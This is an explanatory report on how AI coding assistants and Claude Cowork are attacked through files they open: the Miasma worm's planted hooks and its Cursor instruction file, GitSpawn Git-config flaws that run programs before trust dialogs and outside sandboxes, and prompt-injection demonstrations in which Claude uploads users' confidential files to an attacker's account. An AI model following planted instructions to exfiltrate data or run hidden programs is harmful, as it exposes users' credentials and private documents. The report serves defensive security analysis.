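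Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same with newer models. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The study covered only three projects and would probably have missed a moderate effect. The instruction file did plausibly help in one project, where it warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set less often there and finished about a quarter sooner. Khatri also cites earlier work by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files reduced running time.

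Both studies measured whether the code passed tests, but developers write instruction files largely for things that tests don't catch, such as a house style, a preferred library or a part of the code that nobody should touch. An assistant that ignored these files might write working code that the maintainers would reject, or edit something marked as off limits.

That loss mainly affects people who contribute to a project, and they usually have some reason to trust it. Someone who has just cloned a stranger's code to see what it does loses much less. The assistant may choose the wrong tool or run a slow test, but it can still find most of what it needs in the README and the code. For that user, withholding the instruction file from the assistant until they have read it seems worthwhile.

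Claude Code users can already do something like this by excluding particular CLAUDE.md files, or by having Claude Code read only the instructions that their organisation manages centrally, a choice that a project's own settings can't reverse. But users have to know about these options before they open the folder, and the people most at risk are the least likely to know about them.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes a less drastic approach. Its design, CapScope, classes AGENTS.md as untrusted, along with READMEs, source files and command output. The harness controls the model's use of tools and keeps a separate record of permissions for each session. An assistant could still learn which test command to use from a stranger's file, but the file could not affect what the assistant is allowed to do.

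This would also deal with attackers who put the same text in the README, which simply ignoring instruction files would not do. The text would carry less authority there, and the model would see it only if it opened the file, but Kao and colleagues' tests showed that agents follow steps planted in READMEs too.

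## Settings files planted by the Miasma worm

In tests, Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code followed hostile instruction files written by researchers. In June 2026, criminals put such a file into a real Microsoft project, along with three settings files that could start a program without using an AI model. Opening the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code could let the criminals steal the passwords and access keys stored on the user's computer.

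The program was part of Miasma, a worm (malicious software that spreads by itself). Miasma stole credentials and used them to publish infected versions of its victims' software, so each theft could lead to others. ComplexDiscovery's *When the worm targets the assistant* cautiously describes it as one of the first publicly documented worms to use the settings of AI coding agents as a trigger.

### How the attackers reached Microsoft's project

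Attackers had already targeted the project on 19 May, when they uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft programming package, to PyPI, the public collection from which Python programmers install software. The package normally has about 417,000 downloads a month, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, but the malicious versions stayed up for only a few hours. Three security companies traced the upload to stolen credentials and linked it to a group called TeamPCP.

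TeamPCP released the code of its worm, Mini Shai-Hulud, the same month. Miasma is a variant of that worm. Anyone could have adapted the code by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence of who carried out the June attacks.

Miasma first appeared on 1 June, in 32 packages that the software company Red Hat distributes through npm, the JavaScript counterpart of PyPI. At first, the worm ran when someone installed a package. On 3 June the attackers also began adding files directly to GitHub projects. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), a report by the security company SafeDep, examines a commit to the JavaScript project mantine-datatable and four related repositories. The commit planted a program and set up five developer tools to start it.

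A similar commit reached Azure/durabletask, the GitHub repository for Microsoft's package, on 5 June. Kurmi (2026) analysed it for the security company StepSecurity in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*. The commit added five files and did not change the project's source code. Four of the files were triggers that started the fifth, a program. Kurmi points out that defenders have mostly watched for code that runs when someone installs a package, whereas this code ran when someone opened a folder.

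How the attacker got permission to add the files is less clear. Kurmi reports that the commit came from the contributor account the attackers had used in May, while SafeDep reports that the attacker had stolen an access token from a real Microsoft contributor. The Hacker News (2026) quotes three possible explanations from StepSecurity. Microsoft may not have replaced all of the account's credentials after the May attack. The contributor's new credentials may have been stolen when the contributor opened an infected project in an AI coding tool. Or the attacker may have used another person's token and put the contributor's name on the commit. If the third explanation is possible, StepSecurity does not know which account sent the commit, only the name on it.

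Several commentators favour the explanation that Microsoft did not finish cleaning up in May. This is plausible, since only 17 days separated the two attacks, but Toulas notes in *GitHub disables Microsoft repos pushing password-stealing malware* (2026) that nobody has confirmed it.

### Three settings files and one instruction

Three of the four triggers in durabletask were settings, which the tools applied as designed. The fourth was text that a model had to read and act on.

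| Tool | What the attacker planted | What acted on it | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook in the project's settings | The harness | The user trusted the folder and started a session |
| Gemini CLI | A hook in the project's settings | The harness | The user started a session, after trusting the folder if the trust dialog was on |
| VS Code | A task | The editor | The user opened the folder and trusted it |
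| Cursor | An instruction file | The model | The user started a conversation and the model followed the instruction |

The hooks ran at the start of a session, before the user had typed anything. In VS Code, the planted tasks didn't need an AI assistant to run, because the editor runs tasks itself.

The file for Cursor presented the program as a necessary part of setting up the project. This was an ordinary prompt injection, so it could fail if the model recognized the attack or the user rejected the command, though neither safeguard is strong. In 2025, Liu and colleagues tested planted rules in Cursor with approvals switched off, and the editor carried out at least two thirds of the attacks. Nobody has published a success rate for the Miasma file.

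The worm could also start without an editor or assistant. In mantine-datatable, the attackers changed the project's test command so that it started the worm. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* describes two more variants from the same campaign, in PHP and Ruby projects, where the worm ran during routine package management. These routes had no trust dialog and worked whether a person or an assistant ran the command, much like the poisoned test suites in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

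SafeDep proposes judging any such file by what causes a tool to read it, what stands between that event and code running, and whether the file's format can hold a command. By this standard, many more files deserve attention, including Python build settings, the settings of several other editors, and some of Git's own. Reviewers tend to skip these files because they look harmless, and in an ordinary project most of them are.

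All the triggers started the same large, disguised program. It searched the computer for access keys to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, GitHub and npm credentials, and the contents of password managers. It then uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories that it had created. Stolen keys that allowed their owners to publish software gave the worm more projects to infect.

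### The dates and the repository counts

Some accounts date the attack to 3 June and others to 5 June because they describe different events. SafeDep dates the start of the attacks on GitHub projects to 3 June. The commit to Microsoft's durabletask project and GitHub's response both came on 5 June, according to Kurmi. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* treats 3 to 5 June as one wave.

The repository counts also measure different things. GitHub disabled 73 repositories, all Microsoft's, while SafeDep counted every repository where it found signs of the worm, regardless of owner. SafeDep reported "more than 100" in its first report, on 5 June, and 121 in a later article. Totals of 113 and 123 have also circulated, probably from other moments in the same search. The best-supported total is 121, because SafeDep did the original research and settled on that number after revising its earlier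 estimate.

The groups of 73 and 121 repositories overlap by at least one repository, Azure/durabletask, and most of the 73 may never have contained the worm, so adding the two numbers would be a mistake.

### What GitHub's takedown shows

According to OpenSourceMalware, GitHub disabled the 73 repositories in 105 seconds, between 16:00:50 and 16:02:35 UTC. Of these, 49 were from Microsoft's Azure organisation on GitHub, 13 were sets of Azure examples, 10 were from Microsoft's main organisation and one was from its documentation. Phoenix Security's *Miasma Worm Reaches Microsoft Azure and PyPI* (2026) reports that GitHub disabled 39 repositories in 38 seconds, paused for 56 seconds, and then disabled the other 34 in 11 seconds.

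The evidence doesn't show that all 73 disabled repositories were infected, although several news reports treated them that way. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026), for example, states that the worm "compromised" them. Kurmi documents a malicious commit in one Microsoft repository, durabletask. ComplexDiscovery, which did not draw on Kurmi's report, warns that the public record doesn't establish whether the disabled repositories contained the worm. The selection also looks precautionary, because it included nearly everything that the Azure Functions team publishes and even the documentation for Windows drivers.

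OpenSourceMalware infers from the speed that GitHub's automatic abuse detection was responsible. The speed rules out someone clicking through the repositories by hand, but it fits equally well with staff preparing a list and running a script, which could also produce two bursts with a pause between them. According to the notice shown to visitors, GitHub's staff made the decision because of a violation of the terms of service. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, later said that "we temporarily removed some repositories". Neither company has publicly explained who made the decision.

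By Kurmi's account, the malicious commit had been in durabletask for hours before GitHub acted. Toulas writes that the incident "was contained within just 105 seconds", but that figure covers only the takedown.

Microsoft was slow to tell users what had happened. One of the disabled repositories, functions-action, contained a tool that other companies' automated systems fetch whenever they publish software to Azure, so their releases began to fail. About three hours after the takedown, Wallen (2026) opened a support thread titled *GitHub action `Azure/functions-action` down*, where a Microsoft moderator attributed the outage to "an internal management issue". The next day, another user asked why Microsoft hadn't mentioned the problem anywhere.

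By 9 June Microsoft had restored all the repositories and told Expert Insights that it had been investigating "potential malicious content". Microsoft did not confirm that durabletask had contained the worm. The public evidence that it had is the commit itself, which both Kurmi and SafeDep examined.

### Who lost credentials

Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded material from the disabled repositories. Those customers were not necessarily victims, since they could have downloaded the files without running anything. Kurmi stresses that cloning the repository was safe and the danger came from opening it.

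SafeDep reports that the attacker hid the durabletask commit in a dormant branch, which may also have kept the number down. When someone clones a project, Git normally puts only the main branch's files in the folder, and another branch's files appear only if the person switches to it. If SafeDep is right, most people who cloned durabletask that day and opened it would not have had the planted settings in their folder. Kurmi's account of the danger to anyone opening the repository would then apply to far fewer people than it suggests.

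The campaign as a whole had victims. The Hacker News counted 95 public repositories with the descriptions that the worm used for repositories of stolen data. ComplexDiscovery cites researchers who found one account with 236 repositories set up to receive encrypted credentials. But one victim could have several repositories, and the worm also spread through npm, where it didn't need an editor or an assistant. We therefore can't tell from these figures how many people lost credentials by opening a folder.

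No public account identifies anyone who was compromised by an infected project. The closest candidate is the Microsoft contributor, but an infected project is only one of StepSecurity's explanations for that compromise. The maintainer of mantine-datatable was harmed in another way, when GitHub suspended his account during the incident and his wife had to post the warning to his users.

The attack was real, but its effects through AI assistants are mostly unknown. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* called the extent of the breach unclear when the news broke, and little has come out about this since.

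### Commit details that looked routine

The attackers tried to make the commits look ordinary to people. The durabletask commit's message described a small code change, but the commit changed no code. The commit was dated 9 March 2020, more than six years before it was made. It also included a marker that stops a project's automated checks from running.

In mantine-datatable, the commit's listed author was GitHub's automation service, and its title was about updating dependencies (the outside packages a project uses), though it updated none. Projects constantly receive dependency updates, often from programs, and few maintainers read them closely. A commit in one of the PHP projects was dated 2017.

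Git makes this easy because whoever creates a commit can freely set its date and author name. A false date can also place a commit among years-old changes, where someone checking the latest work is unlikely to look. A cryptographic signature can show who made a commit. The one in mantine-datatable was unsigned, but so are many legitimate commits.

We don't know whether these details fooled anyone. The attackers had stolen access that let them add files directly, without a reviewer's approval, and there is no report of a maintainer looking at one of the commits and letting it pass. The camouflage more likely served to delay discovery. It was also weak, since anyone who opened the durabletask commit would have seen a message about code above a list of new settings files. Kurmi was also able to establish that the commit arrived on 5 June, despite its false date.

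The worm's commit messages were written for people, and the harmful material was elsewhere. In the GitLab Duo case, by contrast, researchers hid instructions for a model in the commit messages themselves. An assistant asked to summarise a project's recent history might repeat the worm's false description, but it could also compare every message with the files that changed, which busy maintainers rarely do.

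### What the trust dialogs stopped

According to SafeDep's later article, VS Code does not run a folder's tasks until the user trusts the folder, and Claude Code and Gemini CLI do not run a project's hooks until the user accepts their trust dialogs. Gemini CLI may run hooks without asking, however, because Google's documentation describes its dialog as disabled by default. Early accounts made the attack sound more automatic than it was. SafeDep's first report stated that the worm would run "with no further interaction" when a developer opened the folder in VS Code or started Claude Code there.

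A user who declined to trust the folder was therefore safe from the hooks and the task, as long as the dialog appeared. According to SafeDep, it did not appear in scripted runs of Claude Code or when a user updated a project they had already trusted. The update case matters a great deal for an attack on established projects, because the people most likely to download the latest changes are regular contributors, who would have granted trust long before.

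Gemini CLI warns the user again if a hook's command changes, but Claude Code did not when SafeDep compared them. Since version 2.1.0, Claude Code has run hooks at the start of a session without displaying anything. Someone who had trusted durabletask in April and updated it in June could have started a session without noticing that a hook had run.

SafeDep blames the remaining risk on habit, and compares the way developers grant trust with the way people dismiss cookie banners. Habit is surely part of it, but a developer who stopped to think would probably have trusted the folder too. VS Code's dialog asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors, and Microsoft wrote durabletask. It was reasonable to trust Microsoft, but trusting the folder was still a mistake because someone else had added the files.

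Showing the user more detail might not have helped much either. According to SafeDep, the dialog could reveal that a hook existed without making it obvious that the hook led to a program of more than four megabytes. Genuine projects also use hooks, for tasks that Tenable says include preparing the working environment, loading credentials and checking tool versions. A user who saw that a project ran a setup program at the start of each session would therefore have no particular reason to object.

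### The earlier warnings

Security researchers had warned about project settings before June. SafeDep connects the Claude Code part of the attack with two known flaws, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. In both, Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had answered the trust dialog. The first allowed a project to run code, and the second could send the user's Anthropic access key to an attacker's server. Anthropic fixed both before the Miasma attacks.

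The connection is looser than SafeDep implies. Miasma's hooks ran after the user had granted trust, which is when Claude Code is supposed to run them, so a fully updated copy would have run them too. Phoenix Security reports that no part of the campaign has a CVE number. CVE numbers identify flaws in products, and the attackers used a feature. Companies that check their software against lists of known flaws would have found nothing to fix.

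A closer precedent came in May 2026, when the security company Adversa AI reported, under the name "TrustFall", that one click on a trust dialog was enough for an attack in four coding tools. Miasma relied on the same click a few weeks later, though there is no evidence that its creators had read the report.

One reply to this kind of finding is that a user who grants trust has accepted the risk. This argument is much stronger for hooks and tasks than for file names. The trust dialog is there so that users can allow a project to run its own commands, and a tool that blocked those commands even in trusted folders would break many legitimate projects. Microsoft made much the same argument about file names in Copilot Chat, where it was doubtful because people who trust a folder don't expect its file names to direct their assistant.

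Even so, the reply depends on users being able to judge the risk they are accepting. They can decide whether they trust Microsoft, but they can't know whether somebody stole a Microsoft contributor's token that morning, and the dialog gives them no way to find out. The vendor doesn't know much more when the dialog first appears, but it can at least ask again when the commands in a trusted folder change, as Gemini CLI does. That would have addressed the case in which the user had the least warning.

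The vendors' changes so far deal mostly with the first decision. Anthropic closed the two routes around its dialog, and VS Code now opens unfamiliar folders with tasks and agents switched off by default. These changes help someone who has just cloned a stranger's project, but they would do little for a long-standing contributor to a project that criminals have taken over.

### After the code became public

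On 9 June someone published Miasma's full source code on GitHub. Vaughan counts fifteen tools whose hooks it can target, including OpenAI's Codex, while Phoenix Security counts thirteen. Both counts are far higher than the four tools named in the first reports. Other criminals can now reuse the code, so users of tools that the June commits didn't target may still be at risk.

The worm can also move from a project into the user's settings. Tenable found that Miasma searches the home folder for AI tools' settings files and adds a hook to those it finds. The hook starts a copy of the worm stored outside the project. A user who deleted the cloned folder would therefore still have the worm, and could start it again by opening an assistant in an unrelated project.

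SafeDep advises anyone who opened or trusted an infected repository to treat the whole computer as exposed, and to start by replacing the credentials the session could reach, including GitHub and npm tokens and any cloud keys.

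## Repositories handed over as archives and the GitSpawn flaws

Miasma's settings files were part of the projects it infected, so Git copied them along with the code. Git also keeps its own settings in each repository, but an ordinary clone does not copy these. They reach another person only when someone passes on the whole folder, for example as a zip file, through a shared drive or on a USB stick. In September 2026, the company Manifold Security reported that seven coding assistants could run a stranger's program from such a folder without the model being involved.

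### Cloning and copying

Git usually keeps a project's history in a hidden folder named .git, along with settings that apply only to that copy of the project and any hooks its owner has added. A developer might use these settings to put a work email address on one project's commits, or to make Git faster in a very large project.

When someone clones a project, Git fetches the history from the hosting site and creates a new .git folder with fresh settings. The original owner's settings and hooks stay on the owner's computer. But an archive made from a working folder can include the owner's .git folder unchanged, with those settings and hooks. The two copies look the same in a file browser, and their code and history can be identical.

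The risk comes from archives that people make themselves, which can include the .git folder. GitHub's download button leaves that folder out. Archives made by hand are common in some lines of work. Digital Matters' *GitSpawn* (2026) points out that web agencies usually inherit a client's old site as a folder, because the client never had a repository address to give them.

For this kind of attack, a folder from a client calls for more caution than an unknown web address, though most people would be warier of the address. Even an honest client may be passing on a folder that a previous developer prepared, and a dialog about the folder's authors doesn't prompt users to consider who has handled it since.

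### How the harness started the program

Manifold named the flaws GitSpawn. They rely on Git settings that specify a program for Git to run. One of these settings is meant to save time in large projects through a helper program that tells Git which files have changed. Git runs the helper whenever it needs that information, even for a command that only shows the project's status.

Assistants need the same information at the start of a session, and the harness gets it by running Git in the background. If the folder came with an attacker's setting, Git then starts the attacker's program. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the program runs with the user's privileges, outside the assistant's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In some products, including Claude Code, it ran before the user had accepted the trust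 dialog, so declining to trust the folder did not prevent it.

Manifold writes that "the vulnerability is not in the model, or in anything new." The harmful program can finish running before the model receives any text.

The vendors already knew that Git could be dangerous in an unfamiliar folder. Claude Code asks before the model runs Git in a new folder, but its harness ran its own Git commands without asking. Codex ignores an untrusted project's Codex settings, but it still let Git apply the settings in the project's .git folder.

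### Which products have fixes

Manifold reported eight flaws, two in Claude Code and one in each of six other products. OpenAI published three CVE entries for Codex on the same day, 1 September 2026. The table combines the two sets. For products without a known fix, it gives the date of the last public report, and later updates may have closed the flaws.

| Product | Version with the fix | Latest public status |
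|---|---|---|
| goose | 1.44.0 | Fixed by 1 September 2026 |
| Codex, command line | 0.131.0 | Fixed by 1 September |
| Codex Desktop, Mac | 26.519.22136 | Fixed by 1 September |
| Codex Desktop, Windows | 26.519.21041 (Microsoft Store: 26.519.2081.0) | Fixed by 1 September |
| Cursor | Not announced | Fixed by 1 September |
| Claude Code, first flaw | 2.1.196 | Fixed by 1 September |
| Claude Code, second flaw | None known | Unfixed in 2.1.252 on 1 September, and still unresolved according to an article of 28 September |
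| Hermes Agent | None known | Unfixed in 0.21.0 on 1 September |
| Qwen Code | None known | Unfixed in 0.22.3 on 1 September |
| Grok Build | None known | Unfixed in 1.0.13 on 1 September |

The last four flaws may still be open. Products missing from the table may also be vulnerable, since Manifold said it had found the same pattern in more assistants than it named. The developers of Codeep, a smaller coding assistant, found the problem in their own software and released a fix on 19 September.

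Users can't easily learn about these fixes from the vendors. The blog post *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that Claude Code's release notes for the relevant versions don't mention Git or the trust dialog. Cursor also patched its product, but paddo found no advisory. xAI, which makes Grok Build, closed Manifold's report as a duplicate of one it had already filed as "informative", a label for reports that a company doesn't regard as security problems. The developers of Hermes Agent did not assess the report, despite six attempts to reach them.

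paddo also tested the first Claude Code flaw on version 2.1.259, using a harmless program that would leave a mark if it ran. Claude Code did not start it, whereas an ordinary Git command in the same folder did. That is good evidence that the fix works, though the test covered only scripted runs.

Several people found these flaws independently. Five of Manifold's reports were duplicates, and OpenAI credited three unrelated groups for its three CVE entries. OpenAI had a report from one of the finders, Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs, by 2 June, more than three weeks before Manifold first wrote to any vendor, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026). Pwn2Own is a hacking contest.

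If that many researchers noticed the problem within a few months, criminals could have noticed it too. There is no public sign that they used it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), an entry on one of the Codex flaws, lists no known exploitation as of 1 December 2026. This is less reassuring than it would be for an attack like Miasma, which left public commits on GitHub, because a zip file sent to one person leaves no public trace.

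### Why one Codex flaw scored 9.8

The severity scores for the three Codex flaws can be misleading. Two score 7.3 out of 10 (high) and the third scores 9.8 (critical), although all three let an attacker's program run with the user's privileges once the user opens a prepared folder.

The difference comes from how the assessors classified the route of attack. The 7.3 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) is based on a local attack that requires user interaction. The 9.8 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) is based on a network attack that requires none, but according to the description in the same entry, the user has to open the folder. Zero Day Initiative's advisory on that flaw also lists user interaction as necessary. The lower score therefore fits all three flaws better, and companies that use the scores to decide what to patch first have no good reason to treat the third differently.

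### Three rounds of fixes in Claude Code

Anthropic had dealt with this problem before Manifold reported it. Yaniv Nizry, a researcher at the software company Sonar, found that Claude Code checked the project's Git status before showing the trust dialog. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* explains that Anthropic moved this check to after the dialog in version 2.0.34, released in November 2025.

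That fix was incomplete, because Claude Code still ran several other Git commands before the dialog. They were harder to abuse, and Nizry's first ideas failed, but eventually one of the commands started a program named in the folder's settings. Anthropic fixed this too, in version 2.0.71, by mid-December 2025.

By June 2026 the original behaviour was back. Manifold found it in version 2.1.193, and Anthropic removed it again in 2.1.196. Manifold reported the second flaw in the table on 15 July.

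paddo blames the way Anthropic repaired the problem. On this account, Claude Code now removes dangerous settings each time it runs Git, so every new feature that uses Git has to include the same precaution, and programmers can forget it. VS Code had the same flaw in 2021, and Microsoft's solution was to run no Git commands at all until the user trusted the folder. JetBrains, which makes several popular code editors, fixed its own version of the flaw soon afterwards.

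Waiting for the user to trust the folder is simpler than removing dangerous settings and harder to get wrong, but it protects only people who decline. Someone who receives a client's website as a zip file and wants the assistant to work on it will accept the trust dialog, and Git will then apply the settings in the folder. Removing the dangerous settings can protect that person too, but only if the programmers have thought of all of them. An assistant therefore needs both precautions.

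The argument that users accept the risk when they trust a folder is weaker for Git's local settings than for hooks and tasks, because local settings aren't committed to the repository. The project's maintainers never published them, so neither the user nor anyone else could have found them by reviewing the public repository.

### Should the assistants or Git change?

It is debatable whether Git has a flaw, because it was doing what its documentation describes. The security researcher Justin Steven described this misuse of Git's settings in a March 2022 advisory, which reported the view that the vulnerable part is the tool that runs Git on an untrusted folder. According to paddo, Steven's list of such tools included several code editors and the add-ons that display a branch name in a terminal.

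There are good reasons for this view. A person who types a Git command in a folder has at least chosen to use Git there, whereas an assistant runs Git automatically, even though it can detect that the user has not yet trusted the folder. The makers of coding assistants could also have learned from the editors, whose developers had corrected the same mistake more than three years earlier.

The best argument for changing Git is the work that each tool otherwise has to do. Codeep's *v3.4.1* (2026), the release notes for its fix, lists more than fifteen kinds of setting that can make Git start a program. Codeep now disables them on every Git call, checks the separate settings of any projects nested inside the main one, and refuses to run Git if it can't read the settings completely. Its developers attacked their own fix in seven rounds of testing. OpenAI needed three CVE entries for three different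 settings. Every other tool that runs Git automatically would have to repeat this work, and update it whenever Git added another such setting. Git's developers know which settings start programs and could keep the list in one place.

Git took a small step in this direction in 2022, when it added an optional safeguard against repositories hidden inside other projects, which Steven's advisory had also described. The safeguard does not cover a copied folder. When grith, a company that sells a security layer for coding assistants, tested it on Git 2.43.0 with a planted setting, the program still ran. Blanking that setting stopped it, but users can't do this once for all their projects because, as Digital Matters notes, a project's own settings override the user's general ones.

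After someone unpacks an archive, the sender's Git settings are stored where the user's own would be, so Git can't distinguish between them. If Git ignored every setting that starts a program, it would break the setups of people who rely on those programs. An option to stop Git from starting outside programs while it reports a project's status would avoid this, but AI assistants would have to switch it on.

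Even then, the change would take time to reach everyone, because some applications include their own copy of Git and need separate updates. For now the vendors are responsible, because they can protect their users without waiting for Git. A safe option in Git would make future assistants much less likely to have the same flaw.

### Where cloning is not safe either

Digital Matters advises that cloning is safe from any source, "hostile or otherwise". That is true for the GitSpawn flaws but too broad as a general rule, even setting aside the harmful code and text that a clone can contain.

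Git itself had a flaw that broke the rule. A "recursive" clone downloads a project along with any other projects it includes, called submodules. The Hacker News' *Git Patches Flaw That Lets Malicious Repositories Execute Code During Recursive Clones* (2026) reports that a malicious project could use such a clone to run code on the user's computer, because Git mishandled extremely long file paths. The Git project fixed this in November 2026, in version 2.56.1 and in updates to six older series. As of 10 November, Git for Windows had not released a version based on 2.56.1. GitHub advised people without the fix not to clone untrusted projects recursively.

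Flaws in the assistants created other exceptions. In August 2026 Manifold described a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, separate from GitSpawn, that let a cloned project run a command before the user had answered the trust question. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the command ran outside the sandbox even when the user had switched the sandbox on. The flaw was in a feature meant to keep the agent away from the developer's working files. Within three days of the report, Cursor stopped the command from running before the user answered the trust question. It then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. In April, another security company, Novee, had described a different Cursor flaw, CVE-2026-26268, that also limits the advice about cloning.

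Claude Code had a comparable flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.163. According to GitLab's advisory database, an attacker could overwrite files in the user's home folder and run code outside the sandbox. To do this reliably, the attacker needed the user to clone a project containing planted instructions and run Claude Code on it. Unlike GitSpawn, the attack depended partly on the model following those instructions, so a more resistant model might have stopped it.

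OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) describes a high-severity flaw (7.7) in how Claude Code decided whether the user had trusted a folder. Claude Code relied partly on a Git file whose contents it did not check, so a specially made repository could bypass the trust dialog and run code.

Cloning still removes one danger, so anyone who has the choice should clone a project from its original address instead of accepting a copy. But the clone's safety also depends on the versions of Git and the assistant that handle it.

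### Other contents of an archive

An archive can also contain files that were never in the project's history. Developers routinely tell Git to leave out some files, such as private settings and compiled programs, but a zip of the working folder may include them. A recipient who confirms that the project is reputable on GitHub has therefore not checked everything in the zip.

The file names in an archive could also steer an assistant. An assistant asked what is in an archive might list its contents without unpacking it, and the names would then enter the model's context as tool output. After the archive is unpacked, they are ordinary file names, like the ones that steered Copilot Chat and Windsurf.

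Nobody appears to have published a reliable test of whether names inside an unopened archive, or the comments that some archive formats allow, can steer a local assistant. The file name cases make it plausible, but in those products the harness added the names to the user's own prompt. A model may be less likely to follow instructions in a list returned by a tool.

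## Downloaded documents in a personal folder and Claude Cowork

Most people who unpack a Git repository or use the assistants described so far are programmers. They can generally read a command, even if they don't always do so. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, offers much the same assistant to people who may never have used a command line. The files from strangers in their folders are more likely to be contracts or invoices than READMEs.

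### What Cowork does with a folder

The user connects a folder to Claude Cowork and describes a task in ordinary language. Claude plans the work and carries it out while the user does something else. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), suggests tasks such as sorting and renaming downloads, listing expenses from screenshots, or drafting a report from scattered notes. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, described the product as essentially Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that users don't have to set up.

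At launch, the sandbox was a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the user's own. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the sandbox contained the connected folder and Claude's settings folder but none of the user's other files. It also blocked connections to nearly all internet addresses, but allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to work.

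### The leak that PromptArmor demonstrated

Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, the user connected a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates, and gave Claude a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. The Word document appeared to be a skill (a set of reusable instructions), but it also contained text that the user could not see.

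The user asked Claude to analyse the property files with the skill. Claude read the whole document, including the hidden text, and uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. Cowork never asked for approval. The virtual machine allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic, and did not check whose account would receive it.

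This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In another test, a user building an AI tool gave the more resistant Opus 4.5 a malicious guide, and the model leaked customer records. PromptArmor did not report how many attempts either test took.

In both tests the user wanted Claude to follow the document. A skill is much like an instruction file in this respect. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* points out that people were already sharing skills online when Cowork came out. By contrast, a model has less reason to follow instructions in an invoice. PromptArmor states that the attack would also work with a regular document, but it didn't test that in its demonstration.

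### The earlier report on Claude's chat product

*Claude Pirate*, an October 2025 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, provides better evidence about regular documents. Three months before Cowork existed, Rehberger had found the same way to send data out of Claude's chat product, which can also run code. In his demonstration, the user only asked for a summary of a document, but instructions in it led Claude to copy the user's most recent conversation into a file and upload it to the attacker's account. The attack worked on the first attempt, then failed for some time until Rehberger changed the text.

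Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned the safety of the model. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." On 30 October Anthropic confirmed that it accepts reports of such leaks and said it had closed this one because of a mistake in its process.

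Rehberger had also suggested a remedy, which was for the sandbox to let Claude communicate only with the account of the person using it. Anthropic had not fixed the problem when it launched Cowork eleven weeks after the report. (Some press accounts, including Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), place the original flaw in Claude Code, but Rehberger's post is about the chat product.)

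*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reports that after PromptArmor's demonstration, Anthropic confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine. By May 2026 Anthropic had added a program inside the virtual machine that checks all traffic to Anthropic's servers. The program accepts only requests with the credential issued for that session, so it rejects uploads to anyone else's account. Rehberger had proposed a similar fix. This blocks one way to send data out, but as InfoQ (2026) notes, allowing a domain means allowing everything a program can do through it.

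According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026. Claude fetches copies of files from the connected folders through the desktop application. Cowork is therefore no longer strictly a local assistant for these customers, but a stranger's document can still reach it from their computers. Anthropic's account of the fix describes the older, local version, and its current safety guide doesn't mention the check. Anthropic is unlikely to have dropped the check, but users can't easily tell.

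### Could the user have noticed?

When Cowork came out, Anthropic's help page advised people not to give it access to sensitive files, such as financial documents, and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected on launch day that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. PromptArmor later agreed, and added that Anthropic gave this advice while encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops.

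Anthropic had drawn a similar complaint in September 2025, when it recommended that users monitor Claude while using a feature for creating files. *New Claude Feature Turns Into a Hacker’s Playground* (Underhill, 2025) reports that Willison called this "unfairly outsourcing the problem".

PromptArmor's demonstration is a good test of the advice because its screenshots show what the user would have seen. A user who opened the Word document beforehand would have seen only an ordinary skill, so careful reading could not have helped. In Kao and colleagues' experiment, readers failed to recognise planted instructions even when the text was visible.

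While Claude was working, Cowork displayed a line for the running command, which the user could expand to see the entire request. A programmer might have wondered why Claude needed to upload a loan estimate, or why the request contained an unfamiliar access key. Most other people would have seen some code with Anthropic's address in it, which would not look suspicious in an Anthropic product. Because the upload was a single command, the file would probably have been uploaded before anyone had read the command.

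Watching Cowork work is also tedious. When Willison asked it which of his recent blog drafts he had yet to publish, it ran 44 web searches. Few people would inspect each one, because they use an assistant to avoid that sort of work.

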